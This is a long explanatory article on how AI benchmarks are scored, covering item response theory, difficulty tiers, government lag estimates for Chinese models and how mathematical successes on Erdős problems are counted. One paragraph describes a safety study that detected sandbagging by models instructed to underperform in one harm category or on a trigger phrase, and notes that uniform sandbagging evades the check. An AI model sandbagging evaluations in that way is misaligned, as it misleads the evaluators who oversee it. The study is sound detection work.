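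In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much these problems matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, so that the true values were known. They ran four fitting methods (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network of the PSN-IRT type) under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle large benchmarks but could give unreliable item parameters, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve, conditions that are fairly typical of frontier model comparisons.

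With enough models, the problem mostly goes away. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items from the results of 1,000 open-weight models. When it split the models at random into two groups of 500 and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. But only people studying older benchmarks and freely downloadable models can collect results from 1,000 models. On a new benchmark that costs thousands of dollars per run, a simple formula with strong priors is probably the best anyone can do.

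### When one ability is not enough

All the formulas so far assume that a model has a single ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using the responses of 192 models to more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. Here, a model "solves" an item by responding safely, such as by refusing to help with a crime or answering truthfully.

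They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark and then tested how many underlying traits would account for the differences between models. One trait explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless questions that look dangerous. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on the first two benchmarks and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so an average of the three would make it look middling.

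Safety may be an unusually bad case, since abilities in mathematics and programming don't conflict in this way. But Hofmann and colleagues also found that a single scale for their six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks worked worse than six separate scales. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compromises by giving each model a separate ability for each domain but penalising large differences between domains, so the estimates stay close together unless there is clear evidence that the abilities differ.

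The Rasch model is too simple for the safety study's data, because it assumes that all items discriminate equally. The study rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. The two-parameter model lets discrimination vary, but it needs suitable priors to work, because discriminations were hard to estimate even with 192 AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the AI models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items according to one half, and checked the same items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without such priors and 68% with them.

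Evaluators can at least check whether an IRT fit describes a particular model badly. A person-fit statistic compares a model's successes with the pattern expected at its estimated ability, and a model that fails easy items while solving hard ones gets a poor value. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used this statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents its usual behaviour during a test. The researchers told some models to act with extra caution only in one category of harm, and others to do so only on a trigger phrase. With a cut-off that would wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the statistic caught 90% of the first group and 97% of the second, according to the paper's summary. It worked much less well on models told to change their behaviour throughout, because they looked like ordinary models of a different ability.

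Person-fit would be worth reporting next to any ability estimate. The Rasch formula would give models A and B the same ability, but readers could see from a poor person-fit value for B that the two are not alike.

### Whole benchmarks on one scale

IRT normally needs marks for individual items, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, built by the research group Epoch AI, treats each benchmark as if it were one large item. According to the same summary, it puts around 40 benchmarks on a single scale with a statistical model similar in spirit to IRT. The method is that of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the expected score on the benchmark is

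$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

The fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the published scores. It doesn't require every model to have been tested on every benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmarks, but a chain of models tested on both older and newer ones connects them.

But the index can't use any information that a benchmark percentage leaves out, so A and B both enter it as 60%. The formula also assumes that scores follow a smooth S-shaped curve as ability rises, which may not hold for a benchmark with widely mixed difficulties. Suppose half the items have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 4. As ability rises from −2 to 2, the odds on each item grow 55-fold, but the score rises only from 44% to 56%. No single S-curve has a flat stretch in the middle, so the fitted curve must be inaccurate for models somewhere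 on the scale. Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem, because few of them will have their flat stretches in the same place.

### Eight months, or three to six

The most prominent official use of IRT in AI is to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, had put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months".

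CAISI fitted the Rasch formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five domains equally and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It then rescaled the results to resemble chess ratings, so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving an item by ten and a 200-point advantage roughly triples them. One unit of θ is about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1260, each give or take about 28. On an item that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. The eight-month figure comes from release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

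CAISI also published the scores on the nine benchmarks it gave to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% | 6 |
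| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 3 |

The 460-point gap between these two models implies that GPT-5.5's odds of success on every item are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But wherever GPT-5.5 scores below 100%, the odds calculated from the table differ by at most a factor of about five. Averaging over items of mixed difficulty explains some of the discrepancy. In the three-item example, one unit of ability multiplies the odds on each item by 2.7, but the average score rises only from 47% to 58%, which multiplies its odds by 1.6. Averaging does not easily explain the factor of only 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified. More likely, DeepSeek V4 Pro is further behind in some domains than in others, which a scale with one ability per model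 cannot represent.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that the three benchmarks with large gaps account for the large difference on the scale. They pointed out that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used IRT to estimate the rest, that PortBench is private to CAISI, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

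The arithmetic is right, but the objections vary in strength. A different scoring rule for ARC-AGI-2 matters little if it applies to every model in the comparison. Keeping benchmarks private is mostly an advantage, as with the private tests in the Intelligence Index. *How far behind are open models?* found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, and that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The partly estimated cyber score is the weakest point. Estimating a total from a subset is legitimate in IRT, but it adds uncertainty. CAISI's July table includes a margin of error for every CTF-Archive-Diamond score except this one.

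Brand and Lambert also objected to the test conditions. CAISI ran its programming and cyber tasks in a simple standard loop with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. As the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter notes, the test-taker in such tasks is the model together with the software around it, so the estimated ability depends partly on the software.

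DeepSeek's figure also has limits, since the company chose the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its suite beforehand. CAISI calculated that on DeepSeek's selection the model looks level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate was more cautious. In the full passage, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, DeepSeek refers to standard reasoning benchmarks and doesn't mention hacking or software engineering. CAISI's mathematics results, where GPT-5.5 leads by 3 points or less, don't contradict that estimate.

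Other composite measures gave different answers. Brand and Lambert reported that the gap between open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index had stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed it holding fairly steady. CAISI and Epoch AI use closely related formulas, so the choice of tests probably explains more of their disagreement than the formulas do. The Rasch formula gives no extra credit for hard items, and a model's CAISI rating, like its Intelligence Index score, depends heavily on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already objected to treating the gap as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities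 the models differ in.

Later CAISI reports partly addressed that objection. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July about another Chinese open-weight model, used separate scales for overall and cyber capability. GLM-5.2 matched a model about six months older overall, but one only four months older in cyber. The results also depended on test conditions. CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

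Partial credit within an item is another problem. CAISI describes its formula in terms of right and wrong answers, but a program's PortBench score is the percentage of hidden test cases it passes, and CAISI has not explained how it combined the two. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to fit fractional and right-or-wrong results together on a shared ability scale.

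Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using only one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench. The institutes said that this made its confidence interval wider than those of other models. But the interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that writing exploits takes the same ability as other cyber work. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits, its true cyber ability could lie well outside the interval.

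### Items nobody has solved

The scale is least informative about the hardest items. If every model fails an item, a higher difficulty always fits the data slightly better, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped all items on which every model got the same mark, which is common practice and does no harm when the aim is to compare those models. When software keeps such items and reports a finite difficulty for them, that estimate comes mostly from the software's prior.

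The data do give a lower bound on difficulty. Suppose 20 models, each of ability 3, try an item once and all fail. If each had a 14% chance, 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the chance is no higher than 14%. By the Rasch formula, the difficulty is then at least 4.8. With 200 independent failures, the bound rises to 7.2. The data give no upper bound, and an item of difficulty 8 looks the same as one that is impossible because of a mistake in it.

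The lower bound on an unsolved item's difficulty depends on how many attempts the testers made and how able the models were, so it means little without both facts. It can also go out of date quickly. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. Leading closed models solved their first items a few months later, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 had solved some too. An IRT fit at the end of 2025 could have set a lower bound on the difficulty of those items, but it could not have shown which ones models would solve by spring.

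## The case for reporting by difficulty tier

An evaluator who reports results by difficulty tier sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty and gives a separate score for each group. Unsolved items cause no trouble, because "none out of ten" is an ordinary result. In the hundred-item example, models A and B both score 60%, but the tier scores show that they differ, and that A solves most of the easy tier and none of the very hard one. Readers need no statistics to see this, while an ability estimate on an IRT scale takes more explaining.

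Tier scores also show where a model is improving. The overall score can rise because the model improved in some tier, or because a new edition of the benchmark has a larger share of easy items. Tier scores distinguish the two. Readers can also apply their own weights to them, as the buyer with mostly routine work did when comparing A and B.

Somebody has to decide which items are hard, and evaluators have used at least four methods.

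### Expert judgement

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, relies on mathematicians' judgement of difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In remarks that Epoch AI published, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said the research-level problems he saw seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

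FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. After a review for faulty problems, the current version, from June 2026, has 295 and 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Twelve of these are public, and Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the other 285 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4.

Tier 4 makes up only an eighth of FrontierMath's problems, so a model could go from solving none of it to all of it and gain less than 13 points on a combined score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. A combined score would have been about 48%, which would not have shown how the model did on research-level problems. Epoch AI's single figure for Tiers 1 to 3 has the same weakness, since it covers everything from undergraduate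 to advanced graduate work.

By June 2026 the difference between the tiers had almost disappeared for the best models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog and therefore not the most reliable source, reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Tiers 3 and 4 still differ in the problems they contain, but reporting them separately now adds little information about the leading models.

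### Estimated working time

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers checked each task for flaws and estimated how long someone would need to decide on a fix and write it. OpenAI kept 500 tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared the time estimates with the number of lines that the original human fix changed.

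| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 (39%) | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 (52%) | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 (8%) | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 (under 1%) | not given |

OpenAI used these tiers to investigate why GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the Verified set. In the Verified set, 91% of tasks are estimated to take under an hour, compared with 78% in the original. If GPT-4o's success rates on the shorter and longer tasks had stayed the same, this shift could have raised its score to 19% at most, and only if it had solved none of the longer tasks. OpenAI found that scores had risen within the tiers, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset, scores within each tier seemed to stay the same, so the higher overall score came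 from an easier mix of tasks.

The time estimates are rough. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had engineers complete four of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to show how inaccurate the labels are in general, and Brand and Denain note that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code.

CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified in May 2026, but OpenAI has stopped using it. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that remembers the fix for a four-hour task doesn't need the skill to solve it, and a tier score can't distinguish memory from skill.

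### Contest ratings

Competitive programming problems often already have difficulty ratings. On the contest site Codeforces, a problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 584 contest problems and labels them easy up to a rating of 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. More than 99.9% of contestants can't solve the hard ones.

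The best of the 20 models tested, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. No other model solved a hard problem either. Yet o4-mini-high's overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini at medium effort from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved no hard problems.

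Zheng and colleagues took the zeros as evidence of a large gap between models and the best humans. There was such a gap, but the overall rating already implied it. By the usual Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116 would solve a problem rated 3000 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3000-2116)/400}} \approx 0.6\%,$$

and a harder one less often still. What the tiers added was a way of putting this that people who have never seen a chess rating can understand.

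Those results are now out of date. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.2% on LiveCodeBench Pro. This figure covers the whole benchmark, so readers can't tell from it how many hard problems the model solved, if any.

Epoch AI built a difficulty scale from 1 to 10 for school mathematics contests by combining ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, with those of Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Problems from the AIME, a short-answer American contest, fall between 2 and 6, while those from the IMO and its American counterpart, the USAMO, fall between 7 and 9.

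On the 2025 contests, several models scored above 95% at every rating from 2 to 5. GPT-5 had the top score at rating 6, with 69%, but it solved each of those problems at least once in four attempts. At rating 9, no model solved either of the two problems, and Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at a third problem at that rating, from 2024. GPT-5 could solve the problems rated 6, though not reliably, while the models appeared unable to solve those rated 9. An average over all the contests would have combined these two kinds of failure in a single score.

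The scale also changes how impressive a headline score looks. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI scored 83% on the 2025 IMO by solving five of its six problems. Chen rated those five 7 or 8 and the sixth 9, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* points out that the first five were unusually easy for an IMO. According to the same report, Grok 4 Heavy scored 62% on the USAMO. It reliably solved the two easiest problems and one of medium difficulty, which accounts for 50 percentage points, and most of the remaining 12 came from partial credit.

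Models have since passed the top of this scale too. An IMO usually has two problems rated 9, and in July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's contest ("AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", AFP, July 2026).

### Eighteen scales instead of one

A single difficulty label doesn't show why an item is hard. An item with ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, is harder than an item with one, but it requires no more mathematics. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass the ten-sum item only about 60% of the time.

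*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) rates each benchmark item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and sample items for every level. GPT-4o applied the descriptions to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the agreed ratings of five people. The researchers call the resulting set ADeLe.

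A model's ability on one scale is the level at which its fitted success rate crosses 50%. The calculation uses only the items on which no other demand is higher, and fits a falling S-curve to the model's success rate at each level. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on natural science, and it solved 62% of the items in that calculation. Adding 500 more copies of each of the 699 level-5 items would lower that average to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability of 4.3. Unlike an IRT estimate, this number depends on only one model's results, so it doesn't shift when new models arrive.

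The ratings can also predict individual results. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Given one item that a model had solved and one that it had failed, a predictor trained on the ratings gave the solved item the higher chance of success about 84% of the time, averaged over 15 models. For items from benchmarks left out of its training, the figure was 75%. Predicting from overall accuracy gives every item the same chance of success, so it can do no better than 50% on this test.

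Across the 15 models, size mostly determined the scores on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic and quantities. They also did better on questions about what other people believe, which surprised the researchers, although only about 300 items tested that. An overall percentage shows none of this, but a profile of 18 numbers lacks much of the simplicity that makes tiers attractive.

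The work was already dated when *Nature* published it in 2026, because version 1.0 came out in March 2025. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1. The best models still solved a fair share of the level 5 items, so the set had too few items hard enough to find their limits. The ADeLe Team has acknowledged that much more powerful models have appeared since and has asked other researchers to help define newer versions.

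### None out of ten

Dividing a benchmark into tiers leaves fewer items in each, and the hardest tier is often the smallest. Suppose a model could solve a share p of all the items that might have gone into a tier. If the tier's ten items are a random draw from these, the model fails all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with ten failures, at the usual 5% level, comes from

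$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

A model that solves none of ten very hard items might still be able to solve up to about 26% of similar items. This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, which is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ when a model solves none of n items, or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Items tried, none solved | True rate could be as high as | A real or imagined tier of this size |
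|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | SWE-bench Verified, over 4 hours |
| 10 | 26% | the very hard items in the hundred-item example |
| 41 | 7% | FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems |
| 285 | 1% | FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, private problems |

Ten attempts at one item provide less evidence about a difficulty tier than one attempt at each of ten items in it. Deep Think's ten failures on the 2024 problem suggest that its chance of solving that problem was below 26%, but they don't show how it would do on other problems with a rating of 9. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had only three problems with that rating and was assuming they were not extremely odd.

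A bare 0% is worse, because the reader can't calculate an upper limit on the model's true success rate without knowing how many items it tried. In the LiveCodeBench Pro results, the easy and medium percentages all fit 71 problems per tier, so a reader can work out the denominator, but the zeros in the hard column would fit any number of problems.

Small tiers make other comparisons unreliable too. B's two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. If two successes fell at random among A's and B's twenty combined attempts at very hard items, both would go to the same model 47% of the time. B's lead on this tier is therefore weak evidence that B is better at very hard items, even though the tier seems to separate the two models most clearly.

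OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, and Epoch AI reported that even this 30-point difference was not statistically significant. By an exact test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Whole benchmarks can be this small too, and Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 40% on 30 tasks, with a range of 24% to 56%.

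A tier needs about 96 items to give a score near 50% an error bar of 10 points either side. Three tiers with that precision need nearly 300 items in total, and a benchmark with fewer items would do better with two tiers than with five.

### Drawing the boundaries first

The score for a tier depends on where its boundary lies. Suppose a model gets these results on a benchmark's ten hardest items, starting with the hardest: fail, fail, solve, solve, fail, solve, solve, solve, fail, solve. If the hard tier contains only the first two items, the model scores 0%. With four items it scores 50%, and with eight it scores 63%. A developer who has seen the results could choose eight items to make the score look high, and a rival could choose two to make it look low, without either miscounting.

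Reasonable definitions of difficulty tiers differ enough that a developer's choice of definition can change the reported results. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) starts its hard tier at a Codeforces rating of 1901, where one of the site's official ranks begins. A problem rated 1950 is hard in that study but easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. Developers can also leave a tier out. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports LiveCodeBench Pro results for only the easy and medium tiers, and readers who don't know the benchmark has a hard tier wouldn't notice the omission.

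It is sometimes reasonable to use model results to set a tier boundary. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used model failures and expert checks to pick out 51 of its 642 programming tasks as a "Hard" tier, because leading models solve about 99% of the full set. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30. That 16-task gap is 2.5 percentage points on the whole benchmark, which few people would have noticed, and 31 points on the hard tier.

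But a tier made from failed tasks will also include some that the model failed by chance. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 600 tasks, one run will produce about 30 failures. If the evaluator calls those 30 tasks the hard tier, the model scores 0% on it, yet in a second run it would solve about 28 of them. The expert checks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reduce this risk, and a fresh run of both models on the 51 tasks would show how much of the 31-point gap remains. Some of the gap may reflect speed, since 13 of Gemini's failed runs had reached the 50-minute limit.

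The straightforward protection is for a benchmark's authors to publish every item's tier before anyone runs a model, and for developers to report all the tiers with their counts. Developers then can't move a boundary to suit a result, and readers can easily spot an omitted tier. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) goes further by assigning tiers with a rule. It ranks 83 problems from seven programming contests by how many human entrants solved them, ranking each contest separately, and cuts each list into thirds, so model results don't affect the tiers. But the hardest third of an easy contest may be easier than the middle third of a difficult one.

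Fixed boundaries go out of date, as Tier 4's have. When that happens, authors can add a harder tier and leave the old ones unchanged, so that earlier scores keep their meaning. Epoch AI did much the same when it added Tier 4 to the original three.

Two identical scores on the same fixed tier can still come from different items. GPT-5 Pro attempted the old Tier 4 twice, once through its web app and once through Epoch AI's usual software. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six problems each time, for a score of 13%, but only four were the same.

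## The case for listing solved items and counting every attempt

Two runs of GPT-5 Pro each scored 13% and together solved eight different FrontierMath problems, a total nobody could work out from the scores alone. Some mathematicians would prefer evaluators to name every item a model solved and count every failed attempt. The best-known advocates are Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who base their case largely on the Erdős problems.

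The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions and offered prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars for some of them. In 2023 Bloom began collecting the questions on erdosproblems.com. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), by August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, and AI companies had begun to treat it as a benchmark.

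The Erdős problems make an odd benchmark because some are among the hardest in mathematics, while others are minor questions that nobody ever seriously tried to answer. A model that has "solved ten Erdős problems" may have changed a field or only settled ten of the minor questions. So Tao and Bloom want to know which problems a model solved, how hard people had tried to solve them before, and how many other problems the model attempted without success.

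Listing solved items by name is more useful for open problems than for most test items. A bug in SWE-bench Verified matters mainly as a sample of similar bugs, so readers learn little from its name. But a famous conjecture is important in itself, and people who work on it want to know whether it has been resolved, regardless of the model's average score.

### What "open" and "solved" can mean

Tao keeps a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises the page's warnings. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". If a problem stood for 50 years, it's more likely that nobody really tried it than that it resisted 50 years of effort. Some problems listed as open already have published solutions that the site's contributors missed. Because people rarely report failures,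 readers can't use the page to work out how often the tools succeed.

The missed solutions caused trouble early on. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. OpenAI researchers said that the model had "found" solutions. The Decoder remarks that this was technically true, but the model had found them in the literature and had not produced a new proof.

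This was useful work, since search engines had missed some of these results. Google's Gemini later traced the answer to problem 1089 to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. But finding an existing proof and inventing a new one are different abilities, and a "solved" column counts both. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into that column since October. Most of the help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had built an original, valid proof with little human input.

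Even careful users mistook solved problems for open ones. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice. In January he and Price obtained a proof of problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

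In a systematic search published that month, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the search produced new solutions to four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. The success rate is 0.6% if only the new solutions count and 1.9% if the forgotten ones are included.

### One or two per cent

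In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) called the silence about negative results one of the biggest biases in judging AI tools. People and companies have little reason to report that their tool made no progress on an open problem, and reports of failure are much less likely to spread on social media than reports of success.

Tao recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who were recording both the successes and failures of leading models on open problems. Based on their log, he estimated the true success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that still meant about six to twelve solutions, which he thought impressive. But the solved problems were overwhelmingly the easier ones, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

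Six solved problems announced one at a time, with no mention of the other 600, would have given a very different impression.

In the log on the project's site, Ivanisvili and Seven's *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means that a model produced a claimed solution. Mathematicians might not have checked it, so the number of "solved" labels shows only how many solutions have been claimed.

The estimate also has two possible readings. The Decoder reports it as the share of open problems simple enough for current tools to solve with minimal human help, while Tao calls it a success rate in his post. These are the same if the model gets one attempt per problem, but they can differ if it gets more, so a report should give both numbers. For example, a model that gets ten attempts at each of 600 problems and solves 12 of them once each has solved 2% of the problems but succeeded in 0.2% of its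 attempts.

### Nine of 353

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The team ran the agent on every Erdős statement that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Including every translated statement gave the result a clear denominator, and working in Lean left no doubt that the proofs were correct.

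The difficulty was the unit of counting. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were statements, and that one problem could supply several because the collection split some problems into parts and included variants. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems.

| Problems | What the agent settled | Status of the problem in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself, without ambiguity | Solved |
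| 741 | Two readings of the word "density" in its first part, with a third left open | Marked as solved |
| 12 | Two of its three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant, also posed by Erdős | Open |

The agent solved four problems on a strict count and five on a generous one. Dividing either number by 353 would not give the percentage of problems solved, since 353 is the number of statements. The agent's work on problem 26 was better than the count reflects, because it disproved a weaker claim than the one Erdős asked about, which means the original claim is false too.

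The nine include two kinds of partial progress that appeared separately in earlier examples: completing some parts of a problem and settling a different version of it. Reporting only "9 of 353" omits these details, which fit in four table rows.

### The missing denominator

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved well-known problems, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability was still poor. Developers announced successes but not failures, and they often left out how many attempts they had made, how much they had spent on computing, how much people had guided the model and how much of the answer was already in print. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) uses this to explain why people still disagreed about what the tools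 could do. He mentions First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, as an exception.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, three of them posed by Erdős. It said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution.

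theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten proofs. If OpenAI tried only ten problems, the model succeeded every time and a solution cost at most $2,000. If it tried 500, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the model succeeded 2% of the time and a solution cost up to $100,000. The ten proofs are equally correct in both cases, but the number of attempts changes what a mathematician with an eleventh problem and $2,000 should expect.

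### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed more the next time. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 papers by an internal model, in 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classed 63% of the groups as full solutions and reported special cases for another 27%, and 42% of the groups came with a complete proof in Lean. The success rate depends on which of these a reader counts.

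| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |
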